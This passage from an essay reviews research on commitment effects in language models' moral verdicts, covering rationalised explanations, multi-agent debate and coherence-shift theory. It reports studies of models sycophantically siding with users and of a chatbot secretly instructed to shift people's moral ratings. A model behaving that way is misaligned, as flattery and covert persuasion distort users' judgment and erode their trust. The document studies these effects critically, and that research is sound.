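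Suppose a model judges 100 easy dilemmas and 100 hard ones, and rechecks 20 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones. Its verdict changes with the format on 5% of easy dilemmas and 50% of hard ones, whether or not it rechecks. Among the 100 dilemmas it rechecks, 41 verdicts change (1 easy and 40 hard). Among the other 100, 14 change (4 easy and 10 hard). Rechecking seems to roughly triple the instability, but it has no effect, and the rates differ only because more of the rechecked dilemmas are hard.

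Other results fit this explanation. Models disagreed with one another far more on the dilemmas that prompted the most rechecking. Among the ordinary models, editing the story changed verdicts most on posts whose verdicts also varied when the same text was simply run again. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) likewise found models particularly sensitive to irrelevant text in highly ambiguous cases.

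One piece of evidence for the difficulty explanation may be worthless, however. When one model rechecked a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva take as a sign that the dilemma prompts rechecking. Their main text says that models rechecked in 45.8% of all chains of thought, but a table in the appendix gives 85.6%. If the table is right, 85.2% is about what we would expect by chance. A better test would run the same model on the same dilemma many times and compare the runs with and without rechecking.

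### The tea dilemma

One post shows how readily explanations change along with verdicts. The narrator's girlfriend often gets severe anxiety after having caffeine. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey tea, he asked if she was sure and gently tried to dissuade her, and she felt judged. Three of the four models found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

The researchers then replaced the closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??", with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models now blamed the narrator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", Qwen2.5-72B called him "judgmental and unsupportive", and DeepSeek V3 said he had failed to respect her autonomy. These criticisms apply equally to the original post, in which he did the same thing.

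The change came from an edit to the story, not from the order of verdict and explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that explanations rationalise the verdict. This example fits that conclusion, since the models wrote the verdict first, but the new sentence may also have made the narrator seem less considerate and so led to both the verdict and the criticism. Inserting "no one is at fault" or "the narrator is at fault" into the model's reply to the unedited post, and letting the model continue, would show how the verdict alone affects the reasons. The example is also extreme, since this kind of edit raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points across the whole collection.

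### From one verdict to the next

An earlier verdict has a clearer influence when models discuss a dilemma over several turns. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models debate 1,000 of the most disputed Reddit posts. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their first verdicts independently, they disagreed on 33.9% of posts. After each read the other's verdict and reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on only 3.1% of posts, about one in eleven of the disagreements.

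When GPT-4.1 instead read Claude's verdict before giving its own, the two agreed immediately on nearly 90% of posts. This suggests that GPT-4.1 adopted Claude's view in about 70% of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. Much the same information influenced it easily before it had taken a position and hardly at all afterwards. Of all the results on moral questions, this one looks most like a commitment effect, and a stable opinion alone can't explain it.

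Claude showed no such pattern. It gave up its first verdict on 28.2% of posts when debating GPT-4.1. When it read GPT-4.1's verdict before answering, the two agreed on only about 40% of posts, fewer than when they answered independently. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also estimate that a model's odds of giving a verdict were higher if it had given the same verdict in the previous round, by a factor of 8.3 for GPT-4.1, 4.4 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They adjusted for each model's general leanings and for each post, but not for a particular model's view of a particular post, so some of this persistence may come from the model's stable view of the post rather than from having already given the verdict.

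It is harder to establish whether a model's answer to one case affects its answer to the next. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) has the best figures for newer models. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one has a history of heavy drinking or another unhealthy habit. The models could choose either patient or decide at random. They chose the random option 83% of the time when earlier cases and answers were still in the conversation, and 64% when they saw each question alone.

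The models may have been repeating their earlier answers, or reading about a drinker, a smoker and a drug user in succession may itself have encouraged equal treatment. Nobody tested these explanations separately by removing the earlier answers while keeping the cases. The consistency isn't necessarily a fault, since the cases were so similar that a fair judge might well treat them alike.

A description of a past good or bad deed can influence a model's moral choice even when the model had no part in the deed. *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) asked eight small open-weight models to act as a named person who, for example, must decide how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The prompt first described something good, bad or neutral that the person had done in an unrelated situation. In Gemma 2 9B, the most affected model, the probability of the most moral option was 15.4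 points higher after a good deed than after a bad one. Attributing the deed to someone else weakened the effect in four models, but the deed still shifted choices in three. An experiment on carry-over therefore needs a version in which another person gave the earlier verdict.

*The Staircase of Ethics*, by Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), comes closer to testing a model's own choices. Models worked through dilemmas that escalated over five steps, with or without the earlier steps and their own answers in context. Their choices were more coherent from step to step when this history was included. However, the researchers give no numbers for this comparison, and they too added or removed the earlier story along with the answers.

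The earlier case could also affect the next verdict by contrast. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites an old finding that people judge a bad deed less harshly after hearing about a worse one, and notes that its experiments did not present dilemmas to models in sequence. Contrast would make a model more lenient after a grave case, whatever verdict it had given on that case.

None of these experiments measures whether a verdict on a case changes how far a model accepts a general principle. An experimenter could ask a model in one conversation how strongly it agrees that people should respect a partner's choices about their own health. In other conversations, the model would first read the tea dilemma with a randomly assigned verdict for or against the narrator, then rate the same principle. The verdict would be placed in the model's own turn, placed in another person's turn, or blanked out.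 Comparing the ratings would show whether the verdict had an effect beyond the story's, and whether it mattered whose verdict it was.

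## Whether the mechanism resembles human coherence shifts

If a verdict on the tea dilemma changed how strongly a model endorsed a principle about respecting a partner's choices, the change would look like a coherence shift. The usual explanation for coherence shifts in people is parallel constraint satisfaction, in which a verdict and the claims behind it adjust to each other. The theory's equations are precise enough to compare with how a language model processes text.

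### A small network, worked through

In the version used by Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008), in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, each claim and each verdict is a node with an activation a between −1 (fully rejected) and 1 (fully accepted). A link between two nodes has a positive weight w if they support each other and a negative weight if they conflict. The links run both ways, with the same weight in each direction. In every round, node i receives the activation of each node j linked to it, multiplied by the weight of the link:

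inputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

All the nodes then update together:

new aᵢ = (1 − d)aᵢ + inputᵢ(1 − aᵢ), if the input is zero or positive

new aᵢ = (1 − d)aᵢ + inputᵢ(aᵢ + 1), if the input is negative

The decay, d, pulls every activation towards zero. The brackets keep activations within the limits by making an active node respond less to further support and more to opposition (Henninger, 2016, *Parallel Constraint Satisfaction Networks in R*). The rounds continue until the activations stop changing.

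Suppose the Quest case had only two claims. "Smith was spiteful" supports a verdict for Quest, and "the Internet is like a telephone system" supports one for Smith. Each claim has a link of 0.1 to the verdict it supports and −0.1 to the other verdict. The two verdicts are joined by a link of −0.2, the two claims are not linked to each other, and d is 0.05. Each claim also has a link to a source node, whose activation stays at 1. The weight of that link represents how believable the claim is by itself, and is 0.2 for spite and 0.075 for the telephone comparison. Without the verdicts, the claims would settle at 0.80 and 0.60, which correspond to the ratings a student gives before hearing the case.

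In the first round after the verdicts join the network, the Quest verdict receives 0.1 × 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.02, and the Smith verdict receives −0.02. In the second round, the verdicts start to affect the claims. The telephone claim now receives 0.075 − 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.02) = 0.071, so its new activation is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.071 × 0.40 = 0.598.

| Round | Smith was spiteful | Internet is like a telephone | Verdict for Quest | Verdict for Smith |
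|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.020 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.801 | 0.598 | 0.043 | −0.043 |
| 3 | 0.802 | 0.595 | 0.068 | −0.068 |
| 10 | 0.827 | 0.516 | 0.337 | −0.337 |
| 20 | 0.869 | −0.051 | 0.752 | −0.752 |
| Settled | 0.882 | −0.663 | 0.868 | −0.868 |

The network rejects the telephone comparison because Smith seemed spiteful, although spite has no bearing on what the Internet resembles. This influence passes entirely through the verdicts. If the links ran only from claims to verdicts, the claims would stay at 0.80 and 0.60, and Quest would still win, with an activation of 0.78. So a system can reach a confident verdict without any coherence shift.

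The size of the shift depends heavily on the link weights. Glöckner and colleagues used a weaker weight of 0.01 between evidence and options, which would make the claims in this example settle at 0.81 and 0.55.

### How well the network predicts people

Glöckner and colleagues tested the theory on choices much simpler than a lawsuit. In their first experiment, 74 students rated how much they relied on four German weather forecasters and later chose the drier of two holiday destinations. Three forecasters favoured one destination and the fourth favoured the other. After choosing, students relied less on the dissenter and more on the other three. When the researchers made a different forecaster the dissenter, students relied less on that forecaster instead.

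Some loss of trust is reasonable, because a forecaster who disagrees with three others is probably wrong this time. But one disputed forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster's general reliability, and none of the students had learned what the weather turned out to be.

The network's predictions correlated between 0.61 and 0.87 with the students' later ratings of the four forecasters. But the network started from each student's earlier ratings, which would predict the later ones well by themselves. When Glöckner and colleagues adjusted for those earlier ratings, the network's predictions added only a little. They describe that contribution as significant in every analysis, but in one it missed the usual 5% threshold.

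The shifts appeared before people committed to an answer, which matters more for the comparison with models. In a second experiment, 65 students thought about the forecasts but made no choice, and their ratings shifted in the same way. In a third, 60 students considered which of two cities was larger and were told to wait for more information. Their estimate of how well being a state capital predicts size fell from 76.5% to 70.9% after they read that the one city that was a capital lacked a university, an international airport and a top football team.

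Studies of the Quest case also show that a coherence shift in people does not require a commitment. The original study left open whether writing down a preliminary leaning had caused the early shift. To test this, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, had half of 50 students rate the arguments before anyone asked which way they leaned. The researchers report coherence shifts while students were still delaying their decision. In two further experiments, students' ratings of the arguments shifted even when they had only tried to memorise or understand the case.

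### What a language model cannot revise

A standard language model uses causal attention, which means that it calculates each token's activations at every layer only from that token and the ones before it. Adding "I find for Quest" to the end of a case therefore doesn't change the activations for the evidence. Running the whole text through the model again gives the same activations for the evidence, apart from rounding.

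In the worked network, by contrast, the activation of the telephone claim itself falls from 0.60 to −0.66. A language model can't revise its encoding of the telephone argument in this way. It can only produce a new evaluation at a later position, such as just before it writes a rating, where it can draw on its encodings of both the argument and the verdict.

This rules out one mechanism but not the behaviour. The students in the Quest study could look back at the case while deciding, and their judgments of it changed even though the words on the page did not. A model's later judgment can change in the same way while its original encoding stays fixed.

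A model has several ways to produce such a change. It can write a chain of thought that describes the Internet as a kind of publisher, then read that description as it continues. If a user quotes an argument again after the verdict, the model encodes the second copy with the verdict in its context. A model also passes each token through dozens of layers. At a single position, successive layers could in principle adjust a provisional verdict and an evaluation of the evidence to each other, much like rounds of the network. But the number of layers is fixed, so this could not continue until the judgments stopped changing unless the model also wrote something down.

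Causal attention also makes order matter in a way it doesn't in the basic network, where all the claims in the worked example act at once. When a language model reads that Smith was spiteful and then reads the telephone argument, only the first claim can affect how the model encodes the other.

People and models also differ in how they recall earlier ratings. In the Quest study, people's memories of their earlier ratings drifted towards the verdict. Simon and colleagues suggest that the network's final state tends to make its earlier states inaccessible. A model has exact access to any earlier ratings still in its context window, so there is no comparable reason for its recall of them to drift.

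### Shifts before the verdict

Causal attention doesn't prevent a model from shifting before it states a verdict. By the end of a case, the model has read all the evidence, and its activation can already favour one side. Cox and colleagues could often predict small models' answers from such activations before the models had written any reasoning.

It is less clear what those activations represent. Cox and colleagues translated the direction that separated "yes" from "no" answers into the words it made more likely. These tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible" for questions about anachronisms, rather than answer labels. The early signal may therefore be a judgment about the sentence that also settles the answer. In a case with six independent disputes, a coherence shift would mean that leaning towards one party also changed the model's view of the individual disputes, such as the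 telephone comparison. Being able to predict the verdict from early activations does not show that this has happened.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Commitment effects in models have four main explanations. The first is a context effect, in which the model's next words follow from whatever is in the context window. The second is imitation, in which the model has learned from human writing that people stand by what they have said, and continues the text accordingly. The third is that the model treats its own answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. The fourth is that an early internal answer may guide both the written answer and everything after it.

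| Explanation | Who gave the answer | Whether it was a free choice | If the answer is erased | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context effect | Matters only through labels and position in the text | Matters only as a change of wording | Effect disappears | Answer must come before the later judgment |
| Imitation of human consistency | Stronger if the text presents the answer as the speaker's own | Stronger if human writing links choice with sincerity | Effect disappears | Answer must come first, and the speaker's described character matters |
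| Stand-in for evidence | Depends on how reliable the author seems | Stronger, since an answer given under orders says little about the evidence | Effect disappears | Answer must come first, and matters most when the evidence is out of reach |
| Early internal answer | Weaker if a planted answer clashes with the model's own view | Little difference | Effect remains | Judgments lean before the written answer |

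Some of these explanations are compatible. Imitation might explain how training produced a context effect, in which an earlier answer influences a later one. A model could also form an answer internally before writing it, and then be influenced by the written answer.

The results from erasing answers show how the two can combine. With its first answer erased and no advice, Gemma 3 12B still usually gave the same answer again. An early internal answer explains this stability well, since the model could form it again from the question. But when the model could see its first answer, it never changed it and was more confident. One of the other three explanations is needed for that part of the effect.

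The evidence is mixed on whether it matters who wrote the earlier text. Gemma's bias disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model, as imitation predicts. The stand-in explanation also predicts this, because the prompt listed the other model's accuracy as unknown. However, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved towards essays the user had supplied, which fits a broad context effect.

Kumaran and colleagues infer a drive for self-consistency from the authorship result, but this drive may be hard to separate from anchoring. *The dynamics of bidirectional thought* derives both coherence shifts and anchoring from a single network with two-way links. Evidence that a model anchors on a visible answer therefore does not by itself rule out a process like constraint satisfaction.

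Both imitation and the stand-in explanation can account for the effect of choice on GPT-4o's essays. Imitation has some additional support because GPT-4o's response to choice fitted the older human literature better than it fitted the large replication, as we might expect if it had learned from text how people are supposed to behave. Differences in the wording of the prompts may also have contributed.

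The stand-in explanation does not easily explain two results. Gemma's bias remained large when the prompt contained all the relevant latitudes, even though this made a substitute much less necessary. The second result is the reversal Armstrong found in one model when its role changed from survey respondent to assistant. Imitation can explain the reversal more easily, because a respondent and an assistant write differently. But imitation does not easily explain why Gemma 2 showed no attitude change in the simulated boring-task experiment until the researchers built a theory into the program.

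The clearest evidence that a written answer affects later judgments, at least in GPT-4.1, comes from varying the order of answers in the debate experiment. GPT-4.1 usually adopted Claude's moral verdict if it read that verdict before giving its own, but rarely changed its verdict if it had answered first. An early internal answer alone can't explain this difference, because GPT-4.1 could have formed one in both cases. Each of the first three explanations can, and the experiment did not distinguish between them.

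### The case for a functional likeness

Two systems are functionally alike if they do the same job in the same way at some level of description, even if their parts differ. Kumaran and colleagues argue that people and models are alike in this sense because choice-supportive biases in both reflect "a fundamental computational strategy" that maintains self-consistency but makes updating less than optimal.

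Constraint satisfaction theory suits such a comparison because it is a functional theory. Henninger notes that its nodes represent concepts and need not correspond to neurons. A language model's fixed encoding of earlier text is therefore not in itself an objection to the comparison. The resemblance depends on whether the model's judgments of the evidence and its verdict affect each other in the pattern the theory predicts.

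The objection that a model only predicts the next token does not settle the matter either. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that a simple training objective can produce a complicated system. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but nobody concludes that people are "just next-child producers" without real thought. They also criticise the view that attributing cognition to a machine is always a mistake, since researchers have usefully extended concepts such as self-awareness from humans to other animals. Critics should specify which capacity a model lacks and apply the same standard to people.

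*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that two common strategies for debunking claims about model minds are not decisive and tend to assume their conclusions. One strategy points to the fragility of models' humanlike behaviour, and the other to alternative accounts of what causes it.

These arguments rebut one bad reason for denying a likeness, but they don't show that one exists. Hussain and colleagues explicitly set aside whether model cognition is humanlike and make no positive case for it. Their argument also leaves most of the critique of the GPT-4o studies unanswered, because Cummins and colleagues, besides calling the model a text predictor, proposed a specific alternative cause and tested part of it.

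### The case for a surface likeness

The opposing view is that models reproduce what people do without having people's reasons for doing it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied this in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models which one people tended to choose. The models then chose between a guaranteed sum in one currency and a lottery paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

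In one study, the reported choices were uninformative. For example, people had preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were worth the same. Both models still favoured Tenits, and in every session GPT-4o's explanations described the choices as a preference for the currency.

The researchers also told the models about an invented experiment in which people either weighed losses more heavily than equal gains or did the opposite. The models copied the reported tendency about as strongly when the experiment had 43 participants as when it had 10,583. In another study, GPT-4o read the abstract of a scientific paper before deciding whether to accept bets. It weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after an abstract reporting that people weigh them almost twice as heavily, 1.04 times after one reporting almost no difference, and 1.09 times without an abstract.

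Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that models mimic human behaviour in a "surface level and illogical" way. If this extends to commitment, a model might stand by its answer because people in its training data stand by theirs, rather than because its evaluation of the evidence has changed.

However, their experiments did not test commitment, and their prompts described the human behaviour. In the study with scientific abstracts, the prompt also included an instruction to answer "using only the information provided", so GPT-4o may have been following instructions when it copied the reported bias. The mimicry also weakened when it lowered the expected payoff. The popular currency raised the share of models choosing the guaranteed sum by 37.5 percentage points when that choice did not lower the expected payoff, but by only 17 points when it halved the payoff.

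A simple way to extend this work to commitment would be to tell some models, before the two-turn experiment, that people in this task usually keep their first answer, and tell others that people usually revise it. If being told that people revise greatly reduced the bias towards a visible answer, imitation would become a much stronger explanation.

Existing results are evidence against the mechanism functioning much like human coherence shifts. In a constraint satisfaction network, a growing preference for one verdict reduces the weight of the evidence against it. Gemma instead overreacted to opposing advice, even when its first answer was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice supported it, Gemma's confidence was usually above 0.9 already, so Kumaran and colleagues couldn't tell whether supporting advice had gained weight.

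One feature of Gemma's behaviour does resemble a settling network, but it is weak evidence for constraint satisfaction. When its answer was hidden, Gemma had a sharp confidence threshold for switching to a fairly unreliable adviser's answer, and an S-shaped curve fitted its switches much better than a straight line. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule would also have such a threshold.

Human coherence shifts also seem more robust. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports similar shifts in participants with different attitudes, whereas in models, the role named in a system prompt can change the direction of an earlier answer's influence. For now, the effects of a visible answer are therefore better described as superficially similar to human coherence shifts. These experiments did not measure whether models re-evaluate separate pieces of evidence.

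### A direct test

None of these experiments had a model rate each piece of evidence both before and after a verdict. Zhuang and colleagues came closest but collected no ratings before the choice. Running a modified version of the Quest experiment on a language model would fill this gap.

The case should be new, because Holyoak and Simon published their full materials in 1999, and both the case and the results may be in a model's training data. An experimenter could write 100 disputes of the same kind, each with several points that a fair judge could decide independently of one another.

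Each dispute should have two versions that differ in one fact, as when Holyoak and Simon changed Smith's history. The test is whether changing that fact also changes the ratings of unrelated points. Repeating one dispute 100 times would not be an adequate substitute, because runs that start from the same text also start from the same internal state, whereas 100 students start with different opinions. If the model rated each point in a separate branch of the conversation, sampling would make the ratings vary, but they would be uncorrelated across runs even if the model had a strong coherence shift.

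The model would rate every point in a separate conversation, with its own unrelated story, before reading the dispute. It would rate the points again after reading the dispute but before anyone asked for a verdict. The final ratings would come under four conditions:

- the model's own verdict is visible
- the model's own verdict has been erased
- a randomly assigned verdict appears in the model's turn
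- the same assigned verdict appears as another judge's, with equal stated accuracy for both judges

Some ratings should be unrelated to the outcome, such as whether the company's offices were well designed. If these shifted too, the model would just be rating the winning side more favourably overall. Each point should also be worded in opposite ways, so that a tendency to agree with statements cancels out. Having the model rate everything twice without a verdict would show how much its ratings vary on their own.

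Suppose that changing the fact about Smith's motive moved the newspaper rating by 0.6 points before the verdict, by 0.6 with the verdict erased and by 1.5 with it visible. Of the 1.5 points, 0.6 would be a coherence shift formed while reading, and the other 0.9 would come from seeing the written verdict. If the rating moved only when a verdict was visible, and another judge's verdict moved it just as much, a context effect would be enough to explain the shift. If only the model's own verdict moved the rating, even though both verdicts were described as equally accurate, the model would more likely be imitating human consistency than using its answer as evidence.

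Changing where the altered fact appears in the dispute would show where the shift arises. If the fact came last, the model would have encoded the other arguments without it, so any effect on their ratings would have to arise at later positions. If the effect appeared only when the fact came first, it would depend on how the model encoded the arguments that followed.

An experimenter could use a second dispute to test how far the influence spreads. Holyoak and Simon found that students' decisions in the Quest case affected their decisions in a later case about different legal issues. With a model, the experimenter could erase the first verdict but leave the first dispute in place, and see whether the second decision still changed.

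## Consequences for moral reflection with a language model

Whatever their cause, commitment effects matter to people who think through moral questions with a model. Philosophers usually approach such questions by seeking reflective equilibrium, a state in which moral principles and judgments about cases fit together because the thinker has revised both. A model can produce the same fit without revising its first verdict, by adjusting everything else to match it.

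### Revision in both directions

Nelson Goodman described the procedure as it applies to rules of inference. People reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change, and they change a rule if it allows an inference they are unwilling to accept. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his version, a person starts from considered judgments, which are moral judgments they made while well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that explain these judgments, and may revise either the principles or the judgments where they conflict.

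The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes two versions of the method. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match their initial judgments and makes only minor corrections to those judgments. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls endorsed, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant background theories. Any judgment can then change, and even a firm conviction, such as that racial discrimination is wrong, is only a "provisional fixed point".

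Norman Daniels added an independence constraint. Background theories should support a principle on grounds at least partly separate from the judgments the principle explains, so that the same judgment isn't counted twice.

### A broken promise

Suppose Anna promised to help a friend move flat on Saturday. That morning her brother, miserable after a break-up, asks her to come over, and she goes to him instead. A user asks a model whether Anna did wrong. The model answers "No" and then explains that the promise was casual and that her brother needed her. When the user asks for a principle, the model replies that people may break a casual promise if someone close to them is in distress.

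The user asks what would change if Anna had promised to drive the friend to a job interview, and the model answers that this would have been a serious promise. Asked about a colleague in distress, it answers that a colleague isn't close enough. Every answer fits the principle and the first verdict, but only because the model adjusts what counts as "casual" and "close" with each answer. If it had started with "Yes", it could just as consistently have called the same promise serious and answered that the brother could wait until the evening.

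The user might then point out that the friend had turned down another helper because Anna had promised to come. If a promise is serious when people rely on it, the principle no longer excuses Anna, and either the principle or the verdict has to change. If the model redefines "casual" again to keep its verdict, it has reached a narrow equilibrium at best. Worse, it has held its own judgment fixed, when the method is supposed to start from the user's.

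### Three different risks

The model's first verdict may harden, so that good objections don't change it. GPT-4.1 came close to this in the debates about Reddit dilemmas.

The model may also give in to an objection even if the objection is weak. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, most models usually gave up their choice under pressure from the user. If the user calls Anna selfish and the model immediately agrees, its agreement is almost no evidence that she was selfish.

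The remaining risk is that the user treats reasons as independent support when they were fitted to the model's answer. If the model would have given equally plausible reasons for "Yes", the fact that it gave some for "No" is not evidence for "No". Treating it as evidence is the double counting that Daniels's constraint forbids. The reasons may still be useful, because the user can check whether each is true and relevant, but the fact that they all support the same answer shouldn't add to the user's confidence. In a longer-term version of this worry, raised by He and colleagues, people adopt beliefs from models and later models learn from what those people write, so a shared error could become hard to dislodge.

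### How models' advice changes people's judgments

In one large experiment, a recommendation influenced people just as much without reasons as with them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, analysed answers from 1,269 people, collected in May 2023. Participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. They first read a recommendation that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, presented with or without its argument and attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The table shows how many participants judged it right to push.

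| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the source made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a dilemma and rationalise their judgment afterwards. The argument may still have made the advice seem more plausible. People who followed ChatGPT rated the advice's plausibility at 4.31 out of 6 on average with the argument and 3.49 without it. The greater danger of well-fitted reasons may therefore be that they make an accepted verdict seem better founded, rather than that they persuade people to accept it.

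People also change judgments they have already made. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) had 56 younger and 74 older adults judge the bridge dilemma and a version in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley towards one person. Each participant then read a ChatGPT counterargument to their answer. After reading it, 37% reversed their judgment in the bridge dilemma and 32% did in the switch dilemma. Reversals were more common among people who had been less confident, but general trust in AI did not predict them. In the bridge dilemma, older adults with lower cognitive test scores were more likely to side with the counterargument. The study had no group that judged twice without a counterargument, so some participants may have changed their answers anyway. It also had no group that read counterarguments written by a person, so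 the other reversals may not have depended on the arguments coming from a machine.

Some evidence suggests that such changes last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot (Doubao 1.5 Pro, from ByteDance) had secret instructions to change the rating. For the other four, it made small talk.

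When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings on the nine-point scale fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and were 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, though these averages come from only 26 people. Ratings after small talk did not change significantly. The differences between the second and third ratings were also not significant, although the abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks.

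The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time even without persuasion, which would produce the same pattern. The average change in the small-talk condition can't rule this out, because high and low ratings would move in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. Small talk is also a weak comparison, since thinking about the manager for five minutes might change a rating without any persuasion. The shifts did not reliably extend to how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved, so the study gives little evidence that people adjust their other judgments to match a changed one.

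The models in these last two studies argued against the participant, whereas ordinary assistants often take the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases. In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. After eight rounds, those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also trusted the model more. The experiment had no group without a model, so part of the difference may come from the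 critical model making people more willing to apologise.

The sycophantic model mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which can make reasons fit a verdict without stating anything false. In the two-turn experiment, a model's overreaction to disagreement partly offset its tendency to keep its first answer. A user who likes the first verdict has no reason to disagree with it, so nothing offsets that tendency.

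### Models as Socratic partners

Philosophers have proposed several ways to use models for moral reflection, and most don't require the model to revise its own views. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that artificial moral advisors should inspire people to act morally instead of merely telling them what to do. The results on the bridge dilemma support their caution, since people followed a recommendation as readily when it came without reasons.

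*AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) examines other designs, including one in which the user supplies a set of values and the system works out what they imply. This makes users more consistent, but those who start with bad values may become more consistently wrong. The result is again a narrow equilibrium, except that the user's values are held fixed instead of the model's verdict.

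Another design is a neutral Socratic questioner, which asks the user for evidence, points out vague terms and faulty logic, and explains what ethical theories imply. It can do this without a moral view of its own, as long as it questions both sides equally hard. A model whose internal activity already favours one answer might not, but the experiments on early answers did not test this.

Volkman and Gabriels think neutrality is the wrong goal, because Socrates "was a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They propose several AI mentors with distinct views, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, who debate one another and the user. In this design, the user is the one who revises their views. A mentor that holds firm does little harm, because the user knows which tradition it represents. But a virtual Epictetus that abandons Stoicism at the first objection can't show the user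 how a Stoic would reply.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, makes the proposal that depends most on the model changing its mind. The ideal is a philosophy tutor who helps students reach judgments they would still hold after considering the important questions about them. For example, a student may think that knowledge is justified true belief until someone asks about a person who reads the right time from a stopped watch. Koralus argues that the resulting change of view is the student's own, no matter who asked the question.

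However, the tutor's own view guides its choice of questions, so Koralus requires it to seek the same kind of stable judgment for itself. If the tutor settled on a view too early, it would keep choosing questions that favour that view. The user might never see that view, and so could not argue with it.

Models probably don't meet this requirement. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) states that current AI agents don't seek evidence against their core beliefs or revise those beliefs in response. It adds that they generally can't correct their own errors without outside feedback, but it cites a 2023 paper for this, and the claim now looks too strong. In Lee's experiment, Qwen3-4B corrected many wrong multiple-choice answers after only a bare challenge, though that is different from giving up a moral position.

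### When consistency is useful

A model with no stable commitments can't help a user test a position, because if it accepts every objection, the user never learns which ones the position could have survived. Reflective equilibrium also aims partly at coherence, and people often discover that a judgment is mistaken when it conflicts with another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats reflective equilibrium as a possible end state of making a language model's outputs more coherent, and links that process to greater accuracy.

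This is a good argument against wanting models to be endlessly flexible. But we can measure accuracy only where there are right answers to compare with, and even there, Kim and colleagues found that more consistent answers can be worse calibrated. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that initial commitments deserve a presumption in their favour. But she also warns that the mutual support among a set of beliefs "may derive from a judicious disregard for contravening considerations".

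A usefully consistent model describes Anna's promise in the same way whether it is defending or criticising her, and applies the same standard to the job interview. Its verdict can change if the user shows that the friend relied on the promise. A model whose verdict distorts its reasons keeps the verdict and changes how it describes the promise. A single well-argued answer looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the user has to see how the model describes the promise before it gives a verdict, or when it defends the opposite one.

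### Practical remedies

Most of the six available remedies are meant to keep a first verdict from influencing what follows. None has been shown to improve moral verdicts, and two have been tested only on questions with right answers.

| Remedy | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before the verdict | Moral dilemmas | Changed about as many verdicts as moving the instructions did in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study |
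| Fresh conversation | Trivia and coding | No help with trivia; helped one of two small coding models |
| Hiding the earlier answer | Factual and mathematical questions | Removed the extra confidence but not the overreaction to disagreement |
| Several independent answers | Moral dilemmas | Showed which verdicts were unstable |
| Critical-thinking prompt | Opinions, forecasts and paper reviews | Hardly reduced the drift on opinions, as He and colleagues found |
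| Rating considerations first | Moral judgments, in people only | No significant effect |

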